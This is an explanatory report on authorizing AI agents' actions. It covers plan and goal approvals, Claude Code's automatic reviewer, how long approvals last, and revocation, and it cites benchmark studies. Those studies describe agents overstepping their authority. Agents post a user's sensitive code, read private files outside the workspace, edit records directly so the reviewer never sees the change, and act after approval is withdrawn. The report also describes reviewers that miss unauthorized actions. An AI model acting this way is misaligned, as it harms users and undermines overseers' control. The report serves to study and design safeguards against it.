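Some of the overreach may also have been welcome. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people who decided every time approved it. But participants sometimes approved actions like ones they had earlier ruled out. Of the overreach actions that led to a prompt under an "ask" rule, 56 were similar to an example the participant had answered "never" to before the task began, and participants approved 24 of those.

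Yan assigned people to groups at random for the first 100 submissions, then put all new participants in the group with its own rules, which was much smaller than the others. Of the 35 people in that group, 19 joined this way. Without them, the gap between that group and the people who decided every time was 25.0 points (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2), so the later recruits didn't create the result.

Another concern is that the original group had only 16 of the first 94 usable participants, which would be very unlikely if each person were equally likely to be assigned to each group. Perhaps more people gave up when they had to write rules. If so, those who stayed may have differed from the people in the other groups, and random assignment wouldn't correct for that.

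Yan's participants wrote their rules before they saw any action, whereas ConLeash offered a choice of boundaries when a specific call came up. That may be why lasting permissions were so much more popular with ConLeash, although the people and tasks were different too. Yan suggests a similar improvement, in which the agent's software offers a rule for a recipient after the user has repeatedly approved messages to them, and keeps asking about new recipients. After the office manager had approved several payments to one supplier, for example, the software might offer to allow that supplier's invoices up to 2,000 euros. The manager could then judge the rule against real payments, but it could still let through a forged invoice in that supplier's name if the harness didn't check the bank account.

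## Can a person approve a goal or a plan and leave the steps to the agent?

The office manager probably doesn't care which tool calls the agent makes, as long as it settles the March invoices correctly. A program can check payments against supplier lists and payment limits, but these only approximate what the manager wants. The manager could instead approve a goal or a plan and let the agent work out the individual payments. But if the manager isn't asked about each payment, the agent or a second model usually has to decide whether it fits that goal or plan.

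### Plans, goals and limits

A plan approval is consent to a list of steps, such as "open the invoices in the shared folder, match each one to an order, pay those that match and list the rest". A goal approval, such as "settle the March invoices", names only the outcome. The manager can also attach limits to the goal:

- a budget: spend no more than 80,000 euros in total
- a forbidden act: don't change any supplier's bank details
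- a permitted side effect: emailing a supplier to ask for a missing invoice is fine

Taken literally, a goal approval is enormous. Let *s* be a whole sequence of tool calls and *O* the approved outcome. The grant is then a set of sequences,

*G*(goal) = {*s* : *s* achieves *O*},

and it includes sequences in which the agent empties the payroll account to pay the suppliers. With a budget *B*, a set *F* of forbidden calls and a set *P* of permitted side effects, it shrinks to

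*G*(limited) = {*s* : *s* achieves *O*, cost(*s*) ≤ *B*, no call in *s* is in *F*, and side(*s*) ⊆ *P*},

where side(*s*) is everything the sequence changes apart from the outcome itself. The harness can enforce the budget by adding up payments, and it can block forbidden calls that it recognizes. A class boundary, such as a supplier list, can serve as another limit. But the condition "*s* achieves *O*" gives the harness little to check while the agent is working, because one payment rarely shows whether the whole job will come out right.

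How much more exact a plan is than a goal depends on its detail. The step "Pay those that match" leaves the payees and amounts open, so it is a small goal. Approving a plan that lists forty payees and the amount for each is nearly the same as approving each payment separately. A detailed plan is also more likely to fail when something unexpected happens. If the order records are missing, an agent bound to the plan has to stop, while an agent with only a goal might look for the orders in the manager's email.

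The manager may not have wanted the agent to read that email. Zhou and Zhang point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that different routes to the same goal can need different permissions. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them on the user's own system or send them to an outside service. Permission to write the report doesn't settle whether the outside service may have the data.

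### Why users reject more plans than commands

The main argument for approving plans and goals is that people understand purposes better than commands. Someone who can't read shell code can still tell that they didn't ask for a new login page. Users also see a plan before the work starts, when they are still thinking about the task. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, and suggests that users examine plans more closely.

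A person can, but refusing a plan means something different from refusing a single step. The alternative to accepting a plan in Claude Code is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. A user who likes nine steps out of ten may choose it to fix the tenth. If Anthropic counts each revised version as a new plan, and users eventually accept some version of every plan, a 39% rejection rate means an average of only 0.64 revisions per accepted plan (0.39 ÷ 0.61).

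A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose users object to 3% of steps, each independently of the others, and reject a plan if they object to any of it. They then reject a plan with *n* steps with probability

1 − 0.97ⁿ,

which reaches 39% at 16 steps. Real objections aren't independent, and Anthropic doesn't report how long the plans were, but the calculation shows that the higher rate doesn't require any extra attention.

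The two groups of users probably differ as well. Some people ask for a plan because they want to discuss the work first, whereas a permission request interrupts whoever is using the agent. Neither rate shows whether the refusals were right. To test that, researchers would have to slip a dangerous step into a plan, much as Anthropic did with single commands for its 1,053 testers. Although the 39% is good evidence that people engage with plans, it is very weak evidence that reviewing plans helps them catch more dangerous actions.

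### Purchases within signed limits

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, lets a shopper approve a purchase before anyone knows exactly what the agent will buy. Google has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards. According to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 added support for payments made while no human is present.

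AP2 records consent in *mandates*, which are signed digital records that reveal any tampering. If the user is present, they see the finished checkout and approve it along with the payment, which is an exact-action approval. If the user is away, they approve an open mandate in advance, which sets the constraints a purchase must meet to match their intent. AP2's overview calls this record of the user's conditions an Intent Mandate. The agent then finds a purchase that fits, fills in the details and approves a closed mandate on the user's behalf. In both cases, whoever verifies the purchase receives a closed mandate.

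Suppose the manager signs a mandate for one office printer under 300 euros. The signature can prove that the manager set the price limit, but not that the printer will work with the cartridges in the cupboard. The open mandate effectively turns a goal into a class of purchases that software can check, and the agent chooses within that class. This is reasonable for a printer, since the company can lose at most 300 euros. It works less well for the invoices, because a payee and a price limit don't show whether a bill is genuine.

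OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, relies more on the model's judgment. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, explains that an agent should fill in details the instructions leave out, while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world. This guidance is part of the Chain of Command, the Spec's framework for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The model therefore decides what a user's goal covers and which side effects are acceptable, unless the user specifies them.

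### When the agent decides

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents make that decision. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and health care, developed from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

Each task has three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and one or more actions that the instruction doesn't authorize. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post from the user's account. In the researchers' example, the agent overreached by publishing some of the user's sensitive code in a reply, then completed the task by reporting the correct fix.

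The test software didn't block overreach, because the researchers wanted to see what agents would do. Agents could always finish the job without overreaching. They could also ask a simulated user questions. This user refused any proposal outside the task but never explained the task's limits unprompted.

The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was 19.1%, so completing a task did not indicate that the agent had stayed within it.

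| Comparison | Overreach | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Direct harm from the unauthorized action | Yes: 17.9% | No: 20.8% |
| Pressure on the agent | Malicious instructions: 17.6% | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In individual combinations of model and harness, the change ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An agent that reasons longer about how to finish the job may not consider whether it's allowed to. The difference between harmful and harmless overreach could also be chance. However, ordinary pressure led to clearly more overreach than malicious instructions did, so protecting agents against attackers would leave much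 of the problem unsolved.

The 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday work, because the researchers built every task from a known kind of failure and added some pressure to overreach. Ordinary errands should go wrong less often. But the researchers counted only the unauthorized actions they had specified for each task, so they may have missed other things the user wouldn't want. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so we can't infer much from them about jobs that run for hours.

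Agents overreached less in runs where they consulted the user, even after adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task (odds ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.48 to 0.75). But Zhang and colleagues didn't randomly assign agents to ask. Agents that ask may be more careful in general, or the task may have made the boundary easier to notice. Even if asking did help, it might help less with real users. The simulated user never got tired and refused all overreach that the agent proposed, whereas people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action let about 40% of the overreach through.

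Vague instructions make matters worse. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested the programming agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on tasks that involved operating live computer systems. The researchers kept the correct action the same but varied how clearly the instruction stated the intent, the target and the possible damage. Depending on the configuration, 55.8 to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. When the instruction was unclear, the agents usually guessed instead of failing or stopping, and hints that an action could have wide effects barely made them less likely to act.

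### When a second model decides

An agent that has spent an hour on a job is arguably the wrong judge of whether its next step is part of that job. In Claude Code, an automatic reviewer makes this decision for many actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewer.

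The reviewer works in two stages. A quick first check gives only a yes or no and leans toward blocking. If the first check flags an action, a slower one reasons about it before deciding.

When Claude Code requests the review, the reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't get the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user already approved the action. It removes the results because a web page or file might contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including them made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. The disadvantage is that if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether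 the agent looked it up or invented it.

The reviewer is also strict about what a goal authorizes. Anthropic explains that asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The user can clear a block on a dangerous action only by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. So a user can give Claude Code a broad goal, but the destructive steps are supposed to need something close to exact-action approval.

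Some actions stay blocked even if the user asks for them. The built-in example is sending private code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, the user has to leave automatic review or run the command personally. Companies can add their own absolute bans.

Users can also set limits as they work. If a user tells the agent "don't push", the reviewer should block pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the reviewer finds the ban by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove the ban, as it removed Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

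After automatic review blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. Automatic review resumes once the person approves the action. If nobody is there to ask, as in a script that runs overnight, Claude Code still doesn't run the blocked action but carries on with other work.

According to Anthropic, automatic review nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The mode is meant to reduce questions, but AuthorizationBench links asking them to staying within the task. That link may not be causal. If it is, automatic review adds a safeguard but makes less use of an existing one.

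### What the reviewer misses

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped while trying to help Anthropic employees. The reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the reviewer took this to cover a force-push. Goal approval depends on judging which steps the user's words cover, and the reviewer tended to get this wrong. Anthropic writes that it tried to fix this with better instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

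*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) describes an independent test. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many are deliberately vague, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, an answer key lists the items the agent may change. Those items sit right next to similar ones that the agent must leave alone.

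The agents attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these affected at least one item outside the answer key. Claude Code let 115 of the 142 run (81.0%, 95% interval 73.8 to 87.4%). Ji and colleagues used a language model to apply the key to each action, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

| Test | Unauthorized actions missed | Authorized actions blocked |
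|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own data | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| AmPermBench, only actions the reviewer saw | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from actions that never reached the reviewer. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project folder, since programmers can usually inspect and undo them. In AmPermBench, the records of jobs and stored files were files in that folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the records directly, and 51 unauthorized changes went through this way. The test may exaggerate this weakness, because deleting a line from a local file usually doesn't delete anything from a company's cloud storage. But some projects control live systems through such files, and Claude Code still exempts most such edits.

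Excluding those edits lowers the rate only to 70.3%. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the remaining gap. Anthropic used actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterward, and these may have been more obviously wrong. Ji and colleagues designed their requests to fall at the boundary of what the user had authorized, and they warn that the two rates aren't directly comparable. In the tester experiment, the reviewer blocked 89% of commands, but those commands were plainly dangerous, so it didn't have to determine where the user's authorization ended.

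### Rules that nobody stated

AmPermBench's answer key is open to question. In the broadest requests, the user asks the agent to deal with "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, without the word "my", but the key allows the agent to act only on the user's own jobs. A sensible colleague would probably check before cancelling other people's jobs, but the request doesn't exclude those jobs.

In November 2026, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex on the 128 tasks, along with Qwen Code, another programming agent. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of the 24 unauthorized actions it reviewed (54%), compared with 78 of 84 for Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 for Qwen Code (80%). None of the three blocked unauthorized actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

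For Claude Code, the 54% is best compared with April's 70.3%, since both exclude actions that skipped review. The reviewer may have improved, but the evidence is weak because its results varied when the researchers gave it the same 24 actions again. It missed 10 in one round and 16 in another.

They then checked why the 143 actions counted as unauthorized. In 132 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Ji and colleagues had described their key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, but this finding suggests that most of the relevant limits weren't in the requests.

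Therefore, not every miss should be counted as a failure to follow the user's instructions. But Anthropic tells its reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the reviewer still should have blocked many of these actions, because nobody had named the target.

Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem either. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to give a verdict at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorized actions, Claude Code wrongly blocked 134, up from 23. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with stronger reviewers.

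Adding one sentence to each request worked much better. For a request to remove old files, it might say that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to the login component. The researchers gave the reviewers the same actions with and without such a sentence:

| Reviewer | Missed without the limit | Missed with the limit | Wrongly blocked without the limit | Wrongly blocked with the limit |
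|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The reviewers caught more unauthorized actions and wrongly blocked fewer permitted ones, even though stricter review usually increases wrongful blocks. The effect on the agents was even larger. In 384 new runs with the limits included in the requests, no agent proposed an unauthorized action. Claude Code finished with the right result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. Codex rose from 34% to 99%, and Qwen Code from 21% to 49%.

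This is the best evidence so far that a goal with limits is safer than a goal alone, at least when the limits are right. The limits in the study came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user has to think of the limits, and may not know, for example, that a colleague's files are in the same folder. The study didn't test partial or mistaken limits.

A reviewer can also recognize a limit and still let the agent cross it. Codex's reviewer rates each action on how clearly the user authorized it and how much damage it could do. In one round with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 30 actions low on authorization and medium on risk, and it approved 16 of them. For 15 of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or small in scope. Approving them may be sensible if the aim is to prevent serious damage, but a manager who said "don't contact suppliers"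 presumably meant it, even if one polite email would do little harm.

### Exploring first, then approving the plan

People often can't state the right limits at the start because they don't yet know what the agent will find. Zhou and Zhang write that the agent's plan is also usually incomplete when the user hands over the job, so the first approval has to leave room for useful discovery while limiting the actions that can follow.

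One answer is *staged authorization*, in which the person approves limited exploration first and the resulting plan afterward. For the invoices, it could work like this:

1. The manager lets the agent read the March invoices, the orders and the supplier list. The agent may not pay or contact anyone.
2. The agent reports that 36 of the forty invoices match an order, two are duplicates, one is for 3,100 euros and one names a new bank account.
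3. The manager approves the 36 payments and the large one, rejects the duplicates, and phones the supplier about the bank account.
4. The agent makes the 37 payments. Anything else needs a new request.

This takes two approvals, plus one for each later departure from the plan. If there are three departures, the manager answers five requests instead of forty. The manager also doesn't have to foresee every limit, since the exploration turns up the cases that need one. In the job-cancelling tasks, an agent that listed the matching jobs before cancelling any could have shown that some belonged to someone else, and the user could have answered "only mine".

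The November study recommends asking for clarification when the scope is uncertain, but it didn't measure how often agents would need to ask or how much that would slow them down. The low rate of overreach among agents that consulted the user is consistent with the idea of staging but doesn't prove it, since nobody in that experiment approved a plan.

Claude Code's plan mode lets a person approve a plan, but accepting it doesn't limit the agent's permission to the steps listed. Anthropic describes how the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, while the harness normally blocks edits to the source code until the user accepts the plan. Where the automatic reviewer is available, it checks the exploratory commands by default.

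Software could create such a grant from the plan. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, a research system that selects permissions to cover a proposed plan. How closely those permissions match the plan depends on how finely the service divides them. If the bank offers only a "make payments" permission, granting it for the 37 approved payments also allows a thirty-eighth, unless the harness also checks the payee and amount.

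Exploration can itself do harm, so it needs limits too. In one AuthorizationBench run, the user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace, but the agent searched the home folder outside the workspace and read a private finance file. Refusing the plan afterward would not have undone that. For the invoices, the first approval should therefore name the folders the agent may read and exclude payroll.

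The agent may also come across instructions as it explores. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that can influence a decision from authority to make one. If a supplier's invoice includes a request to pay a sister company as well, the agent can mention the request in its plan, but the invoice doesn't give it authority to make the payment. The plan should show where the extra payment came from, because a manager could easily approve one unfamiliar name in a list of 37.

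## How long should an approval last?

The manager who approves 37 payments probably expects the agent to make them that afternoon. If the approval never expires, the agent could still make one of them in June, after the company has sent the goods back. An approval can end in at least six ways:

| The approval ends | Applied to the invoices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| After one use | The agent pays one invoice | The manager has to answer again for the next |
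| After a number of uses | The agent makes 37 payments | Unused payments stay available |
| With the session | The agent pays until the conversation closes | A session can last minutes or days |
| At a set time | The agent pays until 18:00 | A fast agent can do a lot before then |
| When the task ends | The agent pays until it has settled the March invoices | Someone has to decide when that is |
| When someone withdraws it (a *standing grant*) | The agent pays until the manager stops it | The manager has to remember the grant |

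Claude Code's session-long permission to edit files, for example, covers any number of edits. Users can switch it off during the session, but they have to remember to.

Software could also turn repeated single approvals into a standing grant. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future, because people reported clicking through familiar prompts. It is safer to offer the user a standing rule, as Yan suggests, than to infer one from their clicks.

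### How much an agent can do before time runs out

A time limit that suits a person can be far too generous for an agent. An agent that takes 40 actions an hour can take 10 in 15 minutes and 320 in eight hours. The expected loss, or *exposure*, is

*X* = *r* × *h* × *L*,

where *r* is the number of actions per hour, *h* is the number of hours and *L* is the expected loss per action. Suppose one payment in 200 goes wrong and costs the company 1,840 euros. *L* is then 9.20 euros, so the exposure is 92 euros over 15 minutes and 2,944 euros over eight hours. For an agent ten times as fast, even 15 minutes would mean 920 euros.

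These averages hide the worst case. If an attacker takes control of the agent, every payment could be fraudulent, and 320 payments of up to 2,000 euros could cost 640,000 euros. Caps on the number of payments and the total amount prevent this. If the grant allows at most *N* payments, *m* euros per payment and *T* euros in total, the agent can't pay out more than

min(*r* × *h* × *m*, *N* × *m*, *T*).

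If an approval is capped at 10 payments and 15,000 euros in total, the company can lose at most 15,000 euros, whether the approval lasts 15 minutes or eight hours. Caps are less useful when a single action, such as emailing the customer list to a stranger, can do all the damage.

The total matters because an agent can split a large payment. A limit of 2,000 euros per payment stops a transfer of 20,000 euros, but not ten transfers of 2,000. With the 15,000-euro cap on the total, the eighth transfer would fail. The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues has a default limit of five actions or 200 dollars in ten minutes. After that, the agent needs a new approval, and no existing grant can replace it. The gateway counts all actions except reads and combines the count across a user's sessions, so the agent can't reset it by opening another session.

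That default limits the agent's speed but not its total spending. An agent that stayed just under 200 dollars in every ten minutes could spend about 9,600 dollars in eight hours. The gateway's reusable grants therefore have their own caps on uses and total amount, as well as an expiry time. Kodathala and colleagues found that a budget in AP2, the payment protocol, limits total spending only if the company using the protocol records earlier spending and includes it in each check. Otherwise, two payments that are each within the budget both pass, even if together they exceed it.

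A reusable approval can also repeat the approver's mistake. In one set of simulations, an approver who accepted 30% of requests unread let one attack succeed 30% of the time. When the same approver could also choose "allow similar", the attack succeeded 70% of the time, because one careless "yes" covered later actions. For a more attentive simulated approver, the option reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero. The researchers chose how careless each approver was, so these figures illustrate the risk but don't measure how people behave.

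### Passwords, phones and administrator access

On Linux, the `sudo` command lets a user run a program with another account's privileges, often an administrator's. After the user enters a password, `sudo` doesn't ask again for five minutes by default. According to the manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, `sudo` records the password entry separately for each terminal, so entering it in one window doesn't cover an agent working in another. The user can end the period early with `sudo -k`. Debian's *sudoers_timestamp(5)* gives a default of 15 minutes instead of five.

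But the five minutes start again each time the user runs a command through `sudo`. That makes sense for a person, who eventually stops running commands. An agent that runs one every 90 seconds would never reach the limit, so entering the password once could approve its commands all day. For an agent, the clock should start when the person approves and not restart with each action.

Phones tie some permissions to whether the person is using the app. Since Android 11, users have been able to choose "Only this time" when an app asks for their location, microphone or camera, but the app can still use the data many times. According to Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*, access continues while the app is visible and for a short time after the user leaves it, and can last longer if the app has started a service that shows a constant notification. An agent often works while nobody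 is watching, so its harness would need some other sign that the user is still involved.

Android also resets an app's sensitive permissions if nobody has used the app for a few months. This is the default for apps designed for Android 11 or later, and users can turn it on for many older apps (Android Developers Blog, 2021). A harness could delete unused allow rules in the same way, but this would not remove a dangerous rule that the agent uses every day.

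Companies limit their administrators' privileges through *just-in-time access*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Role-Based Access Control* describes this as giving an administrative account privileges only when it needs them to complete a function. In Microsoft's version, an employee who is eligible for a role activates it for a limited period, sometimes with a colleague's approval. Companies can set the maximum period from 1 to 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*, which gives no default. They can also allow permanent assignments.

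Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings Part 3* (2026), from a security consultancy, reports that many organizations set the maximum activation period above four hours. Users can choose a shorter period but often don't. At 40 actions an hour, four hours covers 160 actions and the full 24 hours covers 960. An activated role also works on devices other than the one where the employee activated it, much as a Claude Code subagent could use an approval given to the main session.

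Requests for approval can expire as well. When an employee requests a role in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, approvers have 24 hours to answer before the employee has to ask again. Most of the agent harnesses in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait indefinitely for an answer, so a manager returning from vacation could approve a payment that the agent proposed two weeks earlier.

### What can change while an approval is in force

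*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term *authorization decay* for authority that was valid when given but has since become outdated or excessive. An expiry time only partly solves this, because the agent may finish the job early and still have permission, or lose permission halfway through and have to ask again.

The facts behind an approval can change within minutes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw in which an agent did something its approval didn't cover. In five of them, something had changed after the approval. In one, an OpenClaw user's approval of a script still worked after someone rewrote the script. In another, a queued action still ran after the operator had tightened the rules. The remaining 12 advisories involved no such change, so a shorter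 time limit wouldn't have helped.

Not every change should end an approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes changes that undermine the reasons for giving an agent authority from those that only affect whether it can do the work. Suppose a manager has approved an agent's payment to a supplier. If the bank's website goes down, the agent has to wait, but the manager doesn't need to approve the payment again. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the manager probably does need to approve it again, even though nothing about the agent has changed.

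The task can change as well. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that a programming agent needs more authority when it moves from testing code to publishing it, though the agent is the same. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system that ends permissions with the subtask that needed them. In its example, an agent must carry a timeout setting from one file to another. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests, gets access to the second file when it needs to edit it, and loses that access when the subtask ends.

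Model updates are harder to judge. A new version might interpret "settle the March invoices" more broadly than the version the manager knew. Zhang and Zhang propose that the person set a ceiling on what the agent may ever do and list the changes that leave the approval in force, both at the time of approval. The manager might accept a new version from the same company but not a model from another company. After any other change, the harness suspends the approval before the next consequential action, even one below the ceiling. Good performance may give the agent more authority up to the ceiling but can't raise the ceiling. The proposal is a formal model, so it remains unclear how often suspensions would interrupt real work.

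The approver's role can change too. If the office manager moves to marketing on Wednesday, a rule they stored on Monday shouldn't release a payment on Thursday. To prevent that, the harness has to check on Thursday whether the manager is still allowed to approve payments.

### Checking again before acting

Some jobs require the agent to act long after the approval. On the 3rd, a manager might approve a payment due on the 28th. The manager can approve it on the condition that nobody has paid the invoice, the supplier's bank account hasn't changed, and the manager hasn't withdrawn the approval. Software then checks these conditions on the 28th and asks the manager only if one fails. This lets an approval last longer without adding many prompts.

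Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, makes this check together with the service that carries out the action. The service has to check and act in one indivisible step, because otherwise something could change in between. The check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. Listing the right conditions is harder, since the system can't check a condition that nobody stated.

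A single approval must also meet all the conditions. Suppose the manager approves an invoice and the supplier then corrects it. The manager approves the new version and later withdraws that second approval, but forgets about the first. A badly written program might check separately whether any approval is still active and whether any approval matches the current invoice. Both checks would pass, because the first approval is active and the second matches, but no active approval covers the current invoice.

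Telling agents to respect a withdrawal isn't enough. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The approval or a condition then changed while each agent was working. The agent either got no notice, got a notice, or had a tool to check the current status. The table shows how often agents completed the task without valid approval. Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests.

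| Model | No notice | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Without a notice, the agents could not have discovered some of the changes. But even when they could have found the change with their ordinary tools, they completed more than half of the tasks without valid approval. The three strongest models nearly always respected a notice, but only GPT regularly used the status tool.

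In a separate programming test, those three models tried to publish code after losing permission to do so. All 12 attempts succeeded when the release service didn't check for permission, and none succeeded when it did. With the check in place, the agent published instead to a test environment where it had separate approval in 11 of 12 runs without advance notice, so rechecking stopped the unauthorized release without always ending the work.

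### Why stopping the agent may not stop the payment

Withdrawing an approval prevents new actions only if every service that might act on it is notified in time. Suppose the agent asks the bank on Friday to make a payment on Monday. If the manager withdraws the approval on Friday evening and shuts down the agent, the bank could still make the payment because it already has the instruction.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs that a revocation worked can be misleading. A cancellation message may only mean that a service received the request. Closing the agent's program doesn't stop jobs it has handed to other computers, and canceling its login may not affect work that another service has already accepted. In a small set of tests without outside services, a scheduled action went ahead in all three runs that relied only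 on cancellation or on withdrawing the central permission, but not in runs that also added a block at the receiving end.

The method first prevents the agent from getting new permissions under the old approval. It then blocks that approval at each service and accounts for work already in progress. If a service can't confirm what happened, the result is "indeterminate", even after a long wait. If a helper agent is working for two managers, withdrawing one manager's approval should not stop its work for the other. The method can't recover money that the bank has already sent.

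Ending an approval doesn't always end its effects in older systems either. When a user withdraws a one-time permission, Android closes the app, but that doesn't erase what the app has already sent elsewhere. Microsoft's *Activate your group membership or ownership in Privileged Identity Management* warns that some applications may need the user to sign out before a change in access takes effect. Microsoft's system also can't remove a group's last active owner. If that person's temporary ownership ends, the system retries the removal for up to 30 days, then stops and leaves them as owner.

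A short expiry time is useful when an approval is withdrawn, even if it does little to limit a fast agent's actions. In one version of CommitGate, the approval service gives the agent a single-use reservation that remains valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval. If the reservation lasts one minute instead of a day, the agent has much less time to use it after the withdrawal.

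### Is there a best duration?

No published experiment appears to compare different durations for AI agent approvals. The five minutes in `sudo` and the 15 minutes in UT Austin's sample code are reasonable choices, but neither has been shown to be the best.

The closest evidence comes from *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026), which simulated five self-adjusting computer systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. A program judged whether each proposed action was acceptable, then judged the same action again under later conditions. After eight simulation steps, 5.3% to 48.4% of the verdicts had changed, depending on the system. A step can represent a different amount of real time in each system, so eight steps can't be converted into a single number of minutes.

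Shortening the delay within a system didn't always help. In two systems, about 48% of verdicts had already changed after one step, so acting sooner would have made little difference. In a third, though, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight.

Some of these changes turned a refusal into an approval. Among actions that were acceptable at first, 3.4% to 24.7% had become unacceptable after eight steps. Shraga and colleagues reduced this to at most 1.8% by giving each approval its own duration:

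duration = distance from the limit ÷ recent rate of change.

Suppose the company must keep a minimum balance in its account. If the balance is 12,000 euros above the minimum and has recently changed by about 3,000 euros a day, an approval based on that balance would last four days. A sudden large withdrawal could make the approval unsafe sooner.

These simulations didn't include human approvers or the burden of asking them again, so the manager can't use them to choose between an hour and a day. But they do suggest that approvals shouldn't all last the same length of time. A supplier's bank account may stay the same for years, while the company's own balance can change several times in an afternoon.

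## What do OAuth scopes and capability tokens show?

Software has to record what an approval covers as well as how long it lasts, and ordinary apps did this long before AI agents existed. The most common method is OAuth, the standard behind buttons such as "Connect your Google Calendar". The user approves a kind of access that the calendar service has defined in advance, and the app receives a *token*, a string of characters it sends with each request to prove it has this access. A capability token instead covers one particular thing, such as a single file or payment, and some designs let the holder make a narrower token to pass on.

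### Letting an app use a calendar

Suppose the office manager wants a scheduling app to find free times in their calendar. Under OAuth 2.0, which the IETF published in 2012 as RFC 6749, this usually takes five steps:

1. The app sends the manager's browser to the calendar service with a list of *scopes*. These are short strings such as `calendar:read`, and each stands for a kind of access.
2. The service shows a consent screen with the app's name and the access it wants, and the manager agrees.
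3. The service sends the browser back to the app with a code, which the app exchanges for an *access token*.
4. The app sends the access token with every request, and the service checks that the token's scopes cover the request.
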